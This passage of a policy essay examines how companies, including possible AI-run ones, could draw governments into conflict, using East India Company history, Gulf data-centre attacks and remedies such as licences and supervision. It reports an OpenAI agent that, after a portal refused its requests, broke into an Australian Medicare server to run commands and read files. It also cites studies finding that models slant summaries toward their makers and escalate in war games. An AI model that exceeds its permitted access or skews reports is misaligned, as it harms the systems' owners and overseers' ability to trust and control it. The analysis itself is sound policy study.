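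Few people seem to have read Acutus. Johnston found only four posts on Twitter that linked to it. But its operators made its articles easy for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. If a chatbot used them, an official could repeat a claim from Acutus without having heard of the site. Johnston doesn't show that this happened. A company could use the same method to spread stories about a rival state's military plans, which readers can't easily check. An assessor would have to trace each important claim in a briefing back to a document or a named witness, and count articles that copy one another as a single source.

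### Supplying the analysis that officials use

A company that supplies officials' analysis could change all three beliefs at once by misleading only a few people. It might sell the government economic forecasts, or the AI model that summarises intelligence reports. Officials who use the model may not realise that they are relying on the company's judgement, because they think of the model as office software.

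*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI models play down controversies about the companies that made them. Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI developers, all run by people, and gave them to 21 of the developers' models with 25 different requests. Some requests asked for a summary, and others asked whether the story was accurate or whether to cancel a subscription. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

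The test measures how much more favourably a model treats its own maker, after adjusting for how favourable the model is in general and how bad each story is. A value of 0 would mean no favouritism, while 1 would mean that the model was as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

| Maker | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
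| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear effect |

On the five-point scoring scale, xAI's figure is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's is less than 0.2. A reader of one answer would not notice a difference that small, but a ministry that used the same model for thousands of summaries would get the same slant in all of them. The slant can arise when a model doubts the source of a story. A keyword search found possible signs that Anthropic's models suspected fabrication in 22% of their answers about Anthropic stories, compared with 9% for stories about other companies. In a government office, the same habit would lead a model to question the reports most inconvenient for its maker.

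Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies intended this favouritism. It could also have come from training on text written by employees, or the models could have developed it on their own. The newest models showed the least favouritism, but they may only be better at recognising a test. Two of Anthropic's models sometimes warned readers that Anthropic had made them, which no other company's models did. The study covered only the makers' reputations, and nobody has shown that a model slants its account of a foreign dispute in which its maker has money at stake. An assessor could test for this with the same method, by giving the model pairs of reports that differ only in whether its maker or a competitor stands to gain and comparing its recommendations.

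### Advice in simulated crises

Models may also lean towards confrontation for reasons unrelated to their maker's interests. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons.

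The concern persists with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models could choose from a range of concessions, but none did. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

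These games are poor evidence about real wars. No voters or soldiers would suffer from the models' choices, the designers chose the crisis and the possible moves, and 21 games is a small sample. Real leaders hear from many advisers and have often chosen to compromise. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how models and 214 national security experts handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups' responses were broadly similar, though the models could be more aggressive.

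Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to recommend responses to foreign policy problems and found that some consistently preferred more forceful options than others. The models also tended to recommend milder actions for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. So a government's choice of supplier can change the advice it gets, even if every fact in the briefing is correct. A company could exploit this by choosing a more aggressive model or by writing a deadline into the model's instructions. A model that never suggests a concession would be a bad adviser in the chip dispute.

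An assessor should therefore ask for the model's instructions as well as the briefing. Running the same documents through other models, with the deadline removed or the countries' names swapped, would show how much the recommendation depends on the set-up. The company may object that its instructions are a trade secret, so a government that wants to check them should settle access before it signs the contract.

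### Getting the facts from someone else

The obvious remedy is to buy analysis from competing suppliers. Finke and Casper similarly suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company, or none at all. Competition works if the suppliers have different interests. Two companies that need chips may both exaggerate how easily the government could seize them, and three consultancies may all rent the same model. Officials would need to know who made each supplier's model and what its maker stands to gain from the dispute. A supplier that would lose from a war is especially useful, though it is also biased.

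Governments can also score forecasts once the outcome is known. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose a company always says 0.65 when the true chance is 0.5. Its average score would be about 0.27, against 0.25 for an honest forecaster. Because the gap is so small, it would take roughly 180 independent forecasts to distinguish the bias from bad luck, and governments fight far too few wars to provide that many. Officials can instead score predictions about more frequent events, such as when a factory will open or whether a rival will retaliate against a tariff. But a company could make these predictions accurately for years and exaggerate only in a forecast that could decide whether a government goes to war.

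Access to the raw data lets officials check what the company left out. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows why this matters. Much of the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was questioning. American analysts worked from German reports and had almost no direct contact with him before the war, and he later admitted that he had lied. A government can demand a supplier's underlying records, as Parliament came to do with the East India Company's letters, but the company may still choose what to record. It may also hand over so much that officials need an AI model to read it, and if they use the company's own model, they again depend on the company to tell them what the records contain.

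Information is safest when officials can get it without going through the company. Barnett recommends outside audits, interviews with staff and inspectors who work permanently at AI developers, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. He wants governments to use these to track what AI systems can do, but inspectors could also check whether a company that claims to be badly short of chips has a large stock of them. Inspectors who stay for years may grow too friendly with the company, and they can't see what is happening abroad. Satellite images can show how many factories a rival has, provided the agency that interprets them doesn't rent its software from the same company. The government needs its own diplomats to find out from the rival what it would accept in a settlement.

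## Tracing commitments abroad that a government may feel bound to defend

A company can also draw its government into a conflict by building or doing something abroad that the government then finds hard to abandon, even if the company never lobbies or misleads anyone.

Suppose a company from state A has a data centre worth 20 in another country, and a rival state threatens to destroy it. If A's government intervenes, it spends 15 and has an even chance of saving the site, so A expects to lose 25 (15 plus half of 20). If the government does nothing, A loses 20, so it should not intervene. But leaders who abandon their citizens' property may lose support at home and look weak abroad. If they count that as a further loss of 8, they lose 28 by doing nothing, which is more than the 25 they expect to lose by intervening, so they will intervene.

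Whether leaders defend a site also depends on how much it is worth. Leaders who didn't mind looking weak would defend only a site worth more than 30, but with the penalty of 8 for looking weak, they would defend any site worth more than 14. Both figures assume that voters forgive a failed rescue. A company that wants free protection therefore has a reason to build quickly, make the site large and invite the president to the opening.

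A dispute of this kind can develop in five steps, and somebody could interrupt it at each one:

1. The company commits itself abroad. It signs contracts, ships chips and starts building, or its software acts on a foreign network. The home government can still refuse permission for a building, and disappoints only the company.
2. Customers, lenders and perhaps armed forces come to depend on the project. The company can limit this by keeping backups elsewhere and turning down military work.
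3. The host country or a rival responds with a tax, a seizure or an attack. If the host seized the site, a settlement or arbitration can keep the dispute between the host and the company.
4. The company asks its government for help, or voters demand action without being asked. The government can compensate the company or help it leave, instead of threatening the other state.
5. The government acts and the other state retaliates. Now only the two governments can stop the dispute, and they need a quick way to talk.

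AI agents could speed up the first step, but how much depends on what the company is doing. An above-ground data centre takes one and a half to three years to build, according to an estimate in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), so officials would have time to object even if the agents signed every contract in an afternoon. But an agent can finish breaking into a foreign network before any human knows it has started.

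### How American investors drew in their government

*The Empire Trap* (Maurer, 2013) traces this mechanism through more than a century of disputes over American property abroad, all involving companies run by people. Investors in Central America and the Caribbean first persuaded the American government to help them when helping took little effort. Each intervention then tied American policy more closely to the investors' aims, which made it harder for the government to stop intervening.

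Some investors' contracts gave the American government a role in enforcing them. As Gulati explains in *Empire Lite*, a review of Maurer's book, Latin American government bonds often named senior American officials to judge any dispute. If the borrower stopped paying, receivers whom the United States had chosen or approved took over its tax collection. A private loan could commit American officials to running part of another state. These arrangements usually failed, and the loans went unpaid.

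Gulati points out that before sending gunboats to help an investor, a president would probably have needed reports justifying the action and the approval of Congress, and that taxpayers resented bailing out people who had chosen to invest somewhere risky. But the cost to each taxpayer was small, and Maurer finds that American sanctions or covert action almost always got investors at least the market value of their property. A president who refused the next company would therefore have had to explain why it deserved less. Congress sometimes left the president no choice. The Hickenlooper Amendment of 1962 required the president to cut off aid to countries that took American property without moving to pay for it.

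After Franklin Roosevelt renounced armed intervention in Latin America in 1933, the United States still defended its companies' property there by other means. Roosevelt kept his word when Mexico took over foreign oil companies' property in 1938, but his Treasury suspended an agreement to buy Mexican silver. Mexico eventually paid compensation. Later presidents used aid cuts and the kind of coups that Dube and colleagues studied.

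In Maurer's account, intervention finally ended because international arbitration gave presidents a "credible political excuse not to act". From 1966, a World Bank convention let investors bring claims directly against host governments that had agreed to it, so the White House could tell an angry company to file one. But at about the same time, the Vietnam War made intervention less popular, and many countries soon took over their oil and mines, which left less to fight about. Arbitration probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

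Most of these disputes, like the Cold War coups, involved much weaker countries. A government would have better reasons to refuse to defend a chip factory near a major military power, and far more to lose if it agreed.

### Data centres in the Gulf

Amazon, OpenAI and other American companies have or plan data centres in the Gulf. People run these companies, but their projects show what an AI-run company could commit its government to. The largest is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which should eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. G42, an AI firm that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE got access to Nvidia's chips in return for agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. The $30 billion first phase, Stargate UAE,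 is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

President Trump watched Emirati leaders unveil the plan for the campus in May 2025. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Access to chips makes the campus look like an American government project, though it is not a promise of defence.

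The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck American data centres the next day. According to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*, nobody had deliberately tried to destroy a cloud computing centre in a war before.

| Site | Who ran it | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| Two data centres in the UAE | Amazon | Hit both with drones on 1 March |
| Data centre in Bahrain | Amazon | Damaged it with a nearby drone strike on 1 March |
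| Second site in Bahrain | Amazon | Damaged it in April and probably hit it with cruise missiles on 21 July |
| Stargate UAE | Under construction; G42 leads | Threatened it in a video in April |

Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the first attack in Bahrain to 30 April, but Amazon had already reported damage there in early March, so the later date probably refers to the second site. After the July attack, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed its target. Altawell (2026) noted in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody could confirm this at the time, though satellite images later showed extensive damage.

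By mid-September Amazon had restored only five computing services at each of its Abu Dhabi and Bahrain locations, while more than 130 were still disrupted at each. It also gave up on recovering data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Amazon itself could hardly have prevented the damage. Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders, as WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out, but only a state is likely to have air defences.

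The United States responded by attacking an Iranian data centre, whose owner is unclear. The UAE began redesigning its campus as a network of smaller sites with drone interceptors, and is considering putting some underground. It also let some organisations move their data abroad, despite its usually strict rules. Iran began to threaten the hosts as well as the companies. In October the speaker of its parliament told Gulf governments and investors to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI firms that helped Iran's enemies.

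The attacks show how quickly a commercial building can become a military target. Iran said it hit Amazon because the company provides cloud services to American military intelligence. Amazon does share in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but Truthdig notes that the military may have been using data centres outside the Gulf. This evidence does not show that a company drew its government into the war. The war had already begun, and the United States would have wanted to defend its bases and allies in the region even without any data centres there. The coverage also does not show that Amazon asked for the attack on the Iranian site.

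Exposed data centres might even make a government more cautious. On 29 November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened American data centres in the region if the United States resumed its military action. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that he predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Experts doubted that the damage would be nearly that large, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres*. Even so, a government deciding whether to start a war has to consider the sites it might lose, though an enemy attack on them would give it a reason to retaliate.

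Despite the attacks, companies have continued with more than $100 billion of construction in the Gulf. Amazon and Microsoft both said in August that they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Companies that keep building may just expect the war to end, so an assessor who suspects that one is relying on its government's protection should look at what it does about the risk. A company that keeps backups elsewhere, pays for its own insurance and builds in stages is preparing to bear a loss. Some investors are already looking for safer places, and two Egyptian firms have committed an initial $400 million to data centres, hoping to take business from the Gulf.

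### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system

In June 2026, an AI agent looking for statistics created an issue between two friendly countries. OpenAI had asked the agent about public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

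After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the portal did not hold any.

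This happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing old agent runs. On 10 September, after another 29 days, it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the next day. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard on 19 September, and he announced the breach on 24 September. It is unclear when the American government found out.

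OpenAI's agents obtained data, some of it non-public, from at least five Australian government websites, and the company notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company should have told those affected much sooner, but said it had wanted to understand the facts first. He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

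The diplomatic result was mild, and neither Australia nor the United States is known to have taken any measure against the other because of the breach. Albanese directed his public complaint to OpenAI rather than Washington, conveying Australia's "extreme concern" to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. His government set up a taskforce, began checking whether anyone had broken the law and considered making companies report such incidents. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age reports in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says that the breach added to existing tensions over Australia's rules for American technology companies.

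No human is known to have ordered the intrusion, and nothing suggests that it was meant to provoke Australia. The agent also had no part in running OpenAI. But the outcome might have been very different if the agent had entered a Chinese or Russian defence ministry's network. A rival that found an American company's software there would have trouble telling an accident from espionage. The American government would call it an accident whether or not it was one, so its denial would prove little. This is again Fearon's problem of private information. If the rival then arrested the company's staff or seized its assets, the American government would have to decide whether to defend a company over something its software did months earlier.

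### Which remedies would hold under pressure

The home government can most easily refuse a project before construction starts, when only a plan would be lost. It is therefore more likely to stick to prior approval than to any other remedy, although companies already lobby hard over chip exports and will argue that a rival country's firms will build if they can't. The United States has leverage over such projects, since the UAE had to accept conditions to get its chips, but the reported conditions covered China and investment, not who would defend the campus. Approval can also backfire by making the project look official. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list promoting AI firms as national champions among the ways governments strengthen them. Leaders would find it embarrassing to abandon a company they had promoted in this way. It would be safer to approve a large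 campus in stages, each small enough that the government could accept losing it, and to withhold chips for the next stage until the risk has been reviewed.

Requiring approval does little to control software agents, because an agent can enter a network without a licence. A government can forbid such intrusions, as Parliament once forbade East India Company officials to start wars without orders, but a ban won't prevent accidental ones.

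Having to buy insurance makes a company consider the risk before it builds. If a site worth 20 has a one-in-ten chance of destruction each year, cover should cost at least 2 a year, and a company that can't earn that much should build elsewhere. An insured company also has less reason to ask for a rescue. But private cover may not be available. Insurance costs for data centres have risen sharply, and Egypt Independent quotes a broker saying that some insurers aren't comfortable taking on certain risks.

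The company will then ask the government for insurance, and governments find this hard to refuse. When private insurers withdrew from terrorism risks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a federal backstop meant to last three years and has renewed it ever since. Paying a company for a lost building is much better than fighting over it, but a government insurer that pays out normally takes over the company's claim against the foreign state, which turns a private dispute into one between governments.

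Arbitration is easier for a government to keep to than a flat refusal to act, because leaders can say they are doing something. It also gives tempers time to cool, since cases take years. It works best when a host government has seized property and cares about attracting other investors. It is much less useful against a missile attack by a third country, which is unlikely to have agreed to arbitrate. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981, awarded more than $2 billion to American claimants, but the United States was holding frozen Iranian money that could pay them.

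The home government may come under pressure again if the losing state doesn't pay. In 2012 the United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences because it had not paid arbitration awards to American companies. Maurer warned in 2013 that the arbitration institutions were under strain and that home governments could again be drawn into investors' disputes if those institutions collapsed. Several countries have since left the World Bank system or the treaties that rely on arbitration.

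A government could also announce in advance that it won't defend private assets abroad. Voters and allies would then have no reason to expect a rescue, so staying out would make the government look less weak. In the example, this would work for a site worth 20 if it cut the damage of looking weak from 8 to below 5. The announcement would not be believable for a site worth more than 30, which the government would want to defend anyway. A rival that did believe it might be tempted to target the company's sites.

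Such promises have a poor record in a crisis. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea outside the line he said the United States would defend. North Korea invaded in June, and within days the United States was at war there. The pressure to defend a country was far greater than it would be for a company's property, but the case shows how little an earlier statement binds leaders after an attack. Roosevelt kept his promise in the dispute over Mexican oil, though he had ruled out only armed force.

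Asking the company to waive its government's protection doesn't solve the problem either. Latin American governments long made foreign companies sign a "Calvo clause", giving up the right to ask their own governments for help. In 1926 a claims commission for the United States and Mexico ruled that a company could give up its own right to ask for help in a contract dispute, but not its government's right to act against a breach of international law. A waiver might still help a government that wants to refuse a company's request, because the government could publish the signed waiver.

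Public opinion might make it easier for a government to refuse to defend data centres than it was to refuse to defend oil wells. In the midterm elections of November 2026, American voters supported restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and some social media users responded to Rezaei's threat by jokingly suggesting local sites for Iran to hit. But those votes were about electricity bills, water and noise at home. Opinion could change quickly if an attack killed American staff, and a government can't credibly call a building private if its armed forces store data there. An advance refusal would probably hold only for a small site with no military customers, few staff from the home country and no military base nearby.

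A hotline between governments costs almost nothing to maintain, and it suits accidents like the Medicare breach better than disputes over buildings. But it could have removed only the last nine days of the breach's delay of about three months. For the other 83 days, OpenAI either hadn't recorded the breach or hadn't reported it. Governments would first need to make companies report such incidents within days, even with incomplete facts, to an office that passes serious cases on immediately.

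A government may also refuse to take a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Technical staff may find it easier than ministers to keep talking, because they can exchange server logs without anyone having to apologise. The company would have to supply the logs, and the other government would need a way to check that they were complete.

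## Which checks on the company itself would still work

Parliament admitted in the preamble to its *Regulating Act* of 1773 that the East India Company's charters lacked "sufficient force and efficacy" to prevent abuses. Over the next 85 years it read the Company's letters, supervised its orders, lent it money, made it reapply for its privileges and finally abolished it. Parliament designed these checks for a company run by people. Whether a given check would restrain an AI-run company depends on what made it work then and whether that condition still exists.

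### A charter that expires

A charter with an end date makes the company apply for its privileges again and lets the state change the terms. The Crown could revoke the English charters of the 1690s on three years' notice if they proved unprofitable to the realm, according to *The Government of India*, a digest of the statutes. The *East India Company Act 1793* gave the English Company another twenty years from March 1794. Keith (1922) traces this renewal and the next three in *Speeches and Documents on Indian Policy*.

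| Renewal | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | Very little | Its trade monopoly and its territory, for twenty years |
| 1813 | Its monopoly, except on tea | Its territory, for twenty years |
| 1833 | The right to trade at all | Its territory, for twenty years |
| 1853 | Any guaranteed term, and its free choice of recruits for the civil service | Its territory, until Parliament decided otherwise |

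Parliament also weakened the directors with the *Charter Act 1853*. The Act cut the number of directors who had to consent to major decisions from thirteen to ten, because the board was shrinking and the Crown would now choose a third of its members.

The renewals took away the Company's trade within forty years but did little to prevent wars, because Parliament left it with an army and an empire each time. The Company lost its trade because it had organised rivals. These were merchants in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow, whom the monopoly kept out of the Indian trade and who knew years in advance when to campaign against it. Nobody outside the government had as strong an interest in taking over the army. When Lord Grenville proposed in 1813 that the Crown should rule India directly, Parliament refused. Keith thinks it was reluctant to decide who would then hand out the well-paid posts.

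A company could also buy a renewal of its charter. In 1744 the English East India Company lent the government £1 million at 3% interest, and Parliament extended its monopoly.

Most companies today need no charter and can exist indefinitely, so a government would have to set an end date on something else an AI-run company needs, such as a chip licence or a grid connection. American export licences normally last four years. AI companies also have rivals, as the dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic over chip exports shows. But a twenty-year term is far too long for an industry in which a company could go from a start-up to an indispensable supplier in five. If the term is very short, nobody will lend money for a data centre that may have to close in two years. It would make sense to license the building for a long period and the chips inside it for a short one.

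Whether a licence continues or lapses by default also matters. The East India Company's 1793 monopoly continued after its twenty years unless Parliament gave notice, so the Company benefited from delay. If a licence lapses unless an official renews it, the company has to make the case for renewal.

### Showing letters to ministers

The Regulating Act also gave ministers a right to information. Within fourteen days of receiving letters from India, the directors had to give the Treasury a copy of anything about revenue, and a secretary of state a copy of anything about civil or military affairs.

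This was a weak check on its own. Ministers learned about a war months after it had begun, and the Act did not let them rewrite the directors' reply. The directors also decided which passages were relevant. In 1784 Parliament replaced the rule with a much stronger one that gave a new government board access to all the Company's papers. The directors had to hand over dispatches as soon as they arrived, and the minutes of their meetings within eight days.

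Disclosure worked because the East India Company governed India by letter. The directors got most of their knowledge of events there from dispatches, so a minister with copies knew nearly as much as they did. But neither the directors nor the minister could see what employees in India had left out.

An AI-run company would meet this condition even better, because AI agents do almost all their work in writing. Existing laws are less adequate. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. Both laws cover companies that develop AI, but an AI-run company may only rent it. Neither requires a company to show its government the correspondence that matters here, its messages to foreign ministries and chip suppliers.

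A government could require this of any company above a certain size, with the same fourteen-day limit. A large firm's agents might write thousands of messages a day, so the duty would have to cover a narrow category, such as contracts and correspondence with other states. Officials would also learn trade secrets that a competitor would pay for. The company could avoid leaving a record by hiring someone to have the conversation in person.

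### A supervising board and a ban on war without orders

Parliament passed Pitt's India Act in 1784 to repair the defects of the Regulating Act, after the House of Lords had rejected an earlier bill, according to Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*. It created the Board of Control, a group of up to six ministers and other privy counsellors. Keith reprints the text, which set out a procedure for orders about government, revenue or war:

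1. The directors drafted a letter to India and sent it to the Board.
2. The Board had fourteen days to approve it, or to change it and give reasons.
3. The directors could object, but then had to send whatever the Board finally decided.
4. If the directors failed to produce a draft within fourteen days of a request, the Board could write the order itself.

The Board could send secret orders about war and peace through a committee of at most three directors, who were not allowed to tell the other directors.

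The Act also declared that schemes of conquest were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". The governor-general, who headed the Company's government in India, could not start a war without express orders from the directors or their secret committee. He could act without such orders only if an enemy had begun or was preparing hostilities against the British in India or a ruler whom the Company had promised to defend. He then had to report his reasons to London by the fastest means available.

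One governor-general, Sir John Shore, obeyed by staying out of Indian politics. In 1795 he even let the Marathas, a confederacy of Indian rulers, defeat the Nizam of Hyderabad, who was friendly to the Company. But his successor, Lord Wellesley, attacked Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas in 1803.

The war of 1803 shows how the ban failed. Wellesley both planned the war and judged whether it fell under the exception in the Act. A declaration of war on 1 August took a week to reach him in Calcutta, according to the blog Isegoria, and within hours he ordered attacks he had already planned on four fronts. He told two Maratha rulers that they had gathered large forces on the Nizam's border and clearly meant to attack. The Company had by then promised to defend the Nizam, so this claim fitted the exception.

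London was too far away to correct Wellesley, since a letter took around half a year by sea. He had given his brother Arthur, a general, the power to make war or peace with the Marathas. The two rulers made peace in December 1803. A British Library catalogue entry records that the Board suspended the directors' reply about Arthur's powers on 20 April 1804, almost four months later. The directors secured Wellesley's recall in 1805, but the Company kept most of what he had conquered.

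Anderson (2022), in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, attributes nearly a quarter of important great-power expansions to delegates far from the capital who acted without authorisation. Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* describes two steps, in which the delegates first take territory and the leaders then decide whether to keep it. A ban applies to the first step, but delegates will be tempted to break it if the government usually keeps the gains, because they can expect forgiveness. Faster communications make the first step easier to prevent.

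Distance doesn't explain every war, though. In 1838 the governor-general, Lord Auckland, invaded Afghanistan because he feared Russian influence there. John Hobhouse, then president of the Board, later claimed that the war was his own doing and that the directors had nothing to do with it. A rule against going to war without orders can't prevent a war that the supervisor wants to order.

The modern counterpart is prior approval. Messages now take seconds, so a government no longer has the excuse that it heard too late, but people still need time to decide. An AI-run company's agents could sign hundreds of contracts during a fourteen-day review. Prior approval therefore suits a few large decisions that can wait, such as opening a site abroad, signing a long electricity contract or making an exclusive deal with a foreign ministry.

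The emergency exception needs even more care, because an AI-run company might claim that it broke into a foreign network to stop somebody there from attacking its data centres. American law already forbids private firms to hack back. If a government relaxed that rule, somebody outside the company should be available day or night to decide whether there was an emergency.

Supervision also costs money. Under the Act of 1793, the Company paid the Board's expenses, up to £5,000 a year for its members and £11,000 for everything else. The directors could not withhold the money if they disliked a decision. A levy on AI-run companies could pay for enough staff and computing power to read what the companies submit, as long as the supervisor sets the amount and doesn't collect more when a company grows.

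### Dependence on the state's money and troops

A state can attach conditions to help that a company can't do without. Parliament passed the two most important laws on the East India Company, the Regulating Act of 1773 and Pitt's Act of 1784, when the Company was short of money. The loan that saved the Company in 1773 came with the Regulating Act and a cap on dividends until the Company repaid it. In 1784, Parliament's *East India Company Debts* act let the Treasury postpone £644,743 of customs duties.

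In 1767, when the East India Company was rich, Parliament demanded £400,000 a year for letting it keep its conquests. Keith accuses Parliament of tacitly accepting the misgovernment of Bengal in return. A state that takes a share of a company's profits has a reason not to look closely at how the company makes them. The American government has a similar interest, though in trade rather than conquest, because it takes 25% of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China.

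A large debtor also has some power over its lender. The Company had become "too big to fail", as the Lowy Institute's *Book review* puts it, so the state could hardly make a credible threat to let it collapse. The Company's military dependence gave the state more power over it. When much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, the Company needed British troops to keep control of India, and Parliament took over the following year.

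An AI-run company may never ask for loans or troops, but it can't operate without computing power. The people who supply that computing power can therefore stop the company, though some can do so much faster than others.

| What the company needs | Who can cut it off | When the company feels it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | The supplier, or a government that licenses exports | After a year or more |
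| A rented data centre | The owner or the host government | Within days, unless it has copies elsewhere |
| Electricity | The grid operator or the local government | When backup fuel runs out, often in a day or two |
| A rented AI model | The developer | At once, until it switches to another model |

Banning chip sales works slowly because the company's old chips keep working. If a company replaces a quarter of its chips each year, it still has three quarters of them one year after a ban and half after two. It could lobby a great deal in that time. Cutting off electricity works much faster, but a government will hesitate if hospitals or banks rely on the company. Refusing power for a new data centre would be easier than switching off an existing one.

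Using the company's dependence on chips to restrain it can also make it more likely to push for conflict. If state B in the chip example threatens to stop selling chips unless the company behaves, the company has another reason to want a war. Electricity is a safer form of leverage for the home government, because withholding it at home doesn't involve another state. The company might respond by building abroad, so the government would also need to control chip exports.

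### Taking away the company's forces

In 1896 Britain took away the armed police force of the British South Africa Company, a chartered company founded by Cecil Rhodes that governed what is now Zimbabwe. In the last days of 1895 the company's administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, had led about 500 men, mostly company police, into the Transvaal, a neighbouring Boer republic with rich gold mines. The uprising he expected in Johannesburg never came, and he surrendered on 2 January. Germany's emperor congratulated the Boers by telegram, which caused a quarrel between Britain and Germany.

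The British government then appointed an officer to command the company's police. The company kept its charter and went on governing until 1923, but never invaded another state. The change worked because the police were an identifiable armed force, and the government only had to replace their commander.

A company without forces can still ask its government to start a war. Britain fought the Transvaal from 1899 to 1902 with its own army, and historians still argue over how far mining interests contributed to that war. They also argue over how much the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, had known about Jameson's plan for the 1895 raid on the Transvaal.

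An AI-run company's agents may be able to break into foreign networks. A government can't simply take this ability away, because agents use much the same skills to write software and protect the company's own systems. It could instead let the company block intruders but reserve for itself any decision to strike back. Physical defences are easier to separate from the company. If a data centre abroad needs drone interceptors, the host country's armed forces can operate them, so that at least the company isn't firing at another state.

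### Ending the monopoly, then the company

The wars in India continued after Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly there in 1813. The Company fought the Marathas again from 1817 to 1819 and later took parts of Burma, Sind and the Punjab. Keith considers the annexation of Sind in 1843 inadequately justified. By then the Company no longer traded, so commercial profit can't have been the main motive. It was governing an empire for Britain, which had other reasons to expand.

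Ending a monopoly can increase the number of companies asking for a war. While the East India Company had the exclusive right to British trade with China, it risked losing that whole trade if it offended China. After it lost that right in 1833, private merchants entered the trade, many of them selling opium. When China confiscated their opium in 1839, William Jardine, one of the most prominent merchants, urged the foreign secretary to use force, and Britain went to war.

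States eventually abolished both of the largest chartered companies. The Dutch East India Company (VOC) was insolvent after the war with Britain, and its political allies lost power in 1795, when a French-backed revolution overthrew the Dutch Republic's ruling families. The new government dismissed the directors, nationalised the company and took on its enormous debts. In 1858, after the rebellion in India, the British Parliament ended the English East India Company's rule there despite the company's protest petition.

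Abolition was possible in both cases because the company had already lost its independence. The English Company's shareholders also had little reason to resist. Since 1833 Indian taxes had paid them a fixed dividend of 10.5%, which continued until Parliament bought them out in 1874. The Crown could take over the Company's soldiers and officials, who carried on with much the same work.

The management of an AI-run company would be harder to replace. A government can seize the company's buildings and chips, but may find that only the AI system can run them. If officials keep the system in charge, it may continue to follow the same instructions to grow. To replace it, they would need to have people or another system ready before they took over. Breaking the company up would also achieve little if its successors all used the same model.

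Abolishing one company doesn't stop another from drawing the state into conflict. In 1885, 27 years after the East India Company lost its territory, the king of Burma's government fined the Bombay Burmah Trading Corporation for allegedly exporting logs without paying the full duty. The corporation was a British teak company without an army. Britain sent an ultimatum, invaded and annexed the rest of the country. Fear of French influence probably mattered at least as much as the teak, but the dispute gave Britain an occasion to invade.

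### Companies that can move

A chartered company could not easily leave the state that chartered it. Its main asset was its monopoly, which had value only because that state's courts and navy enforced it, so moving abroad meant giving it up.

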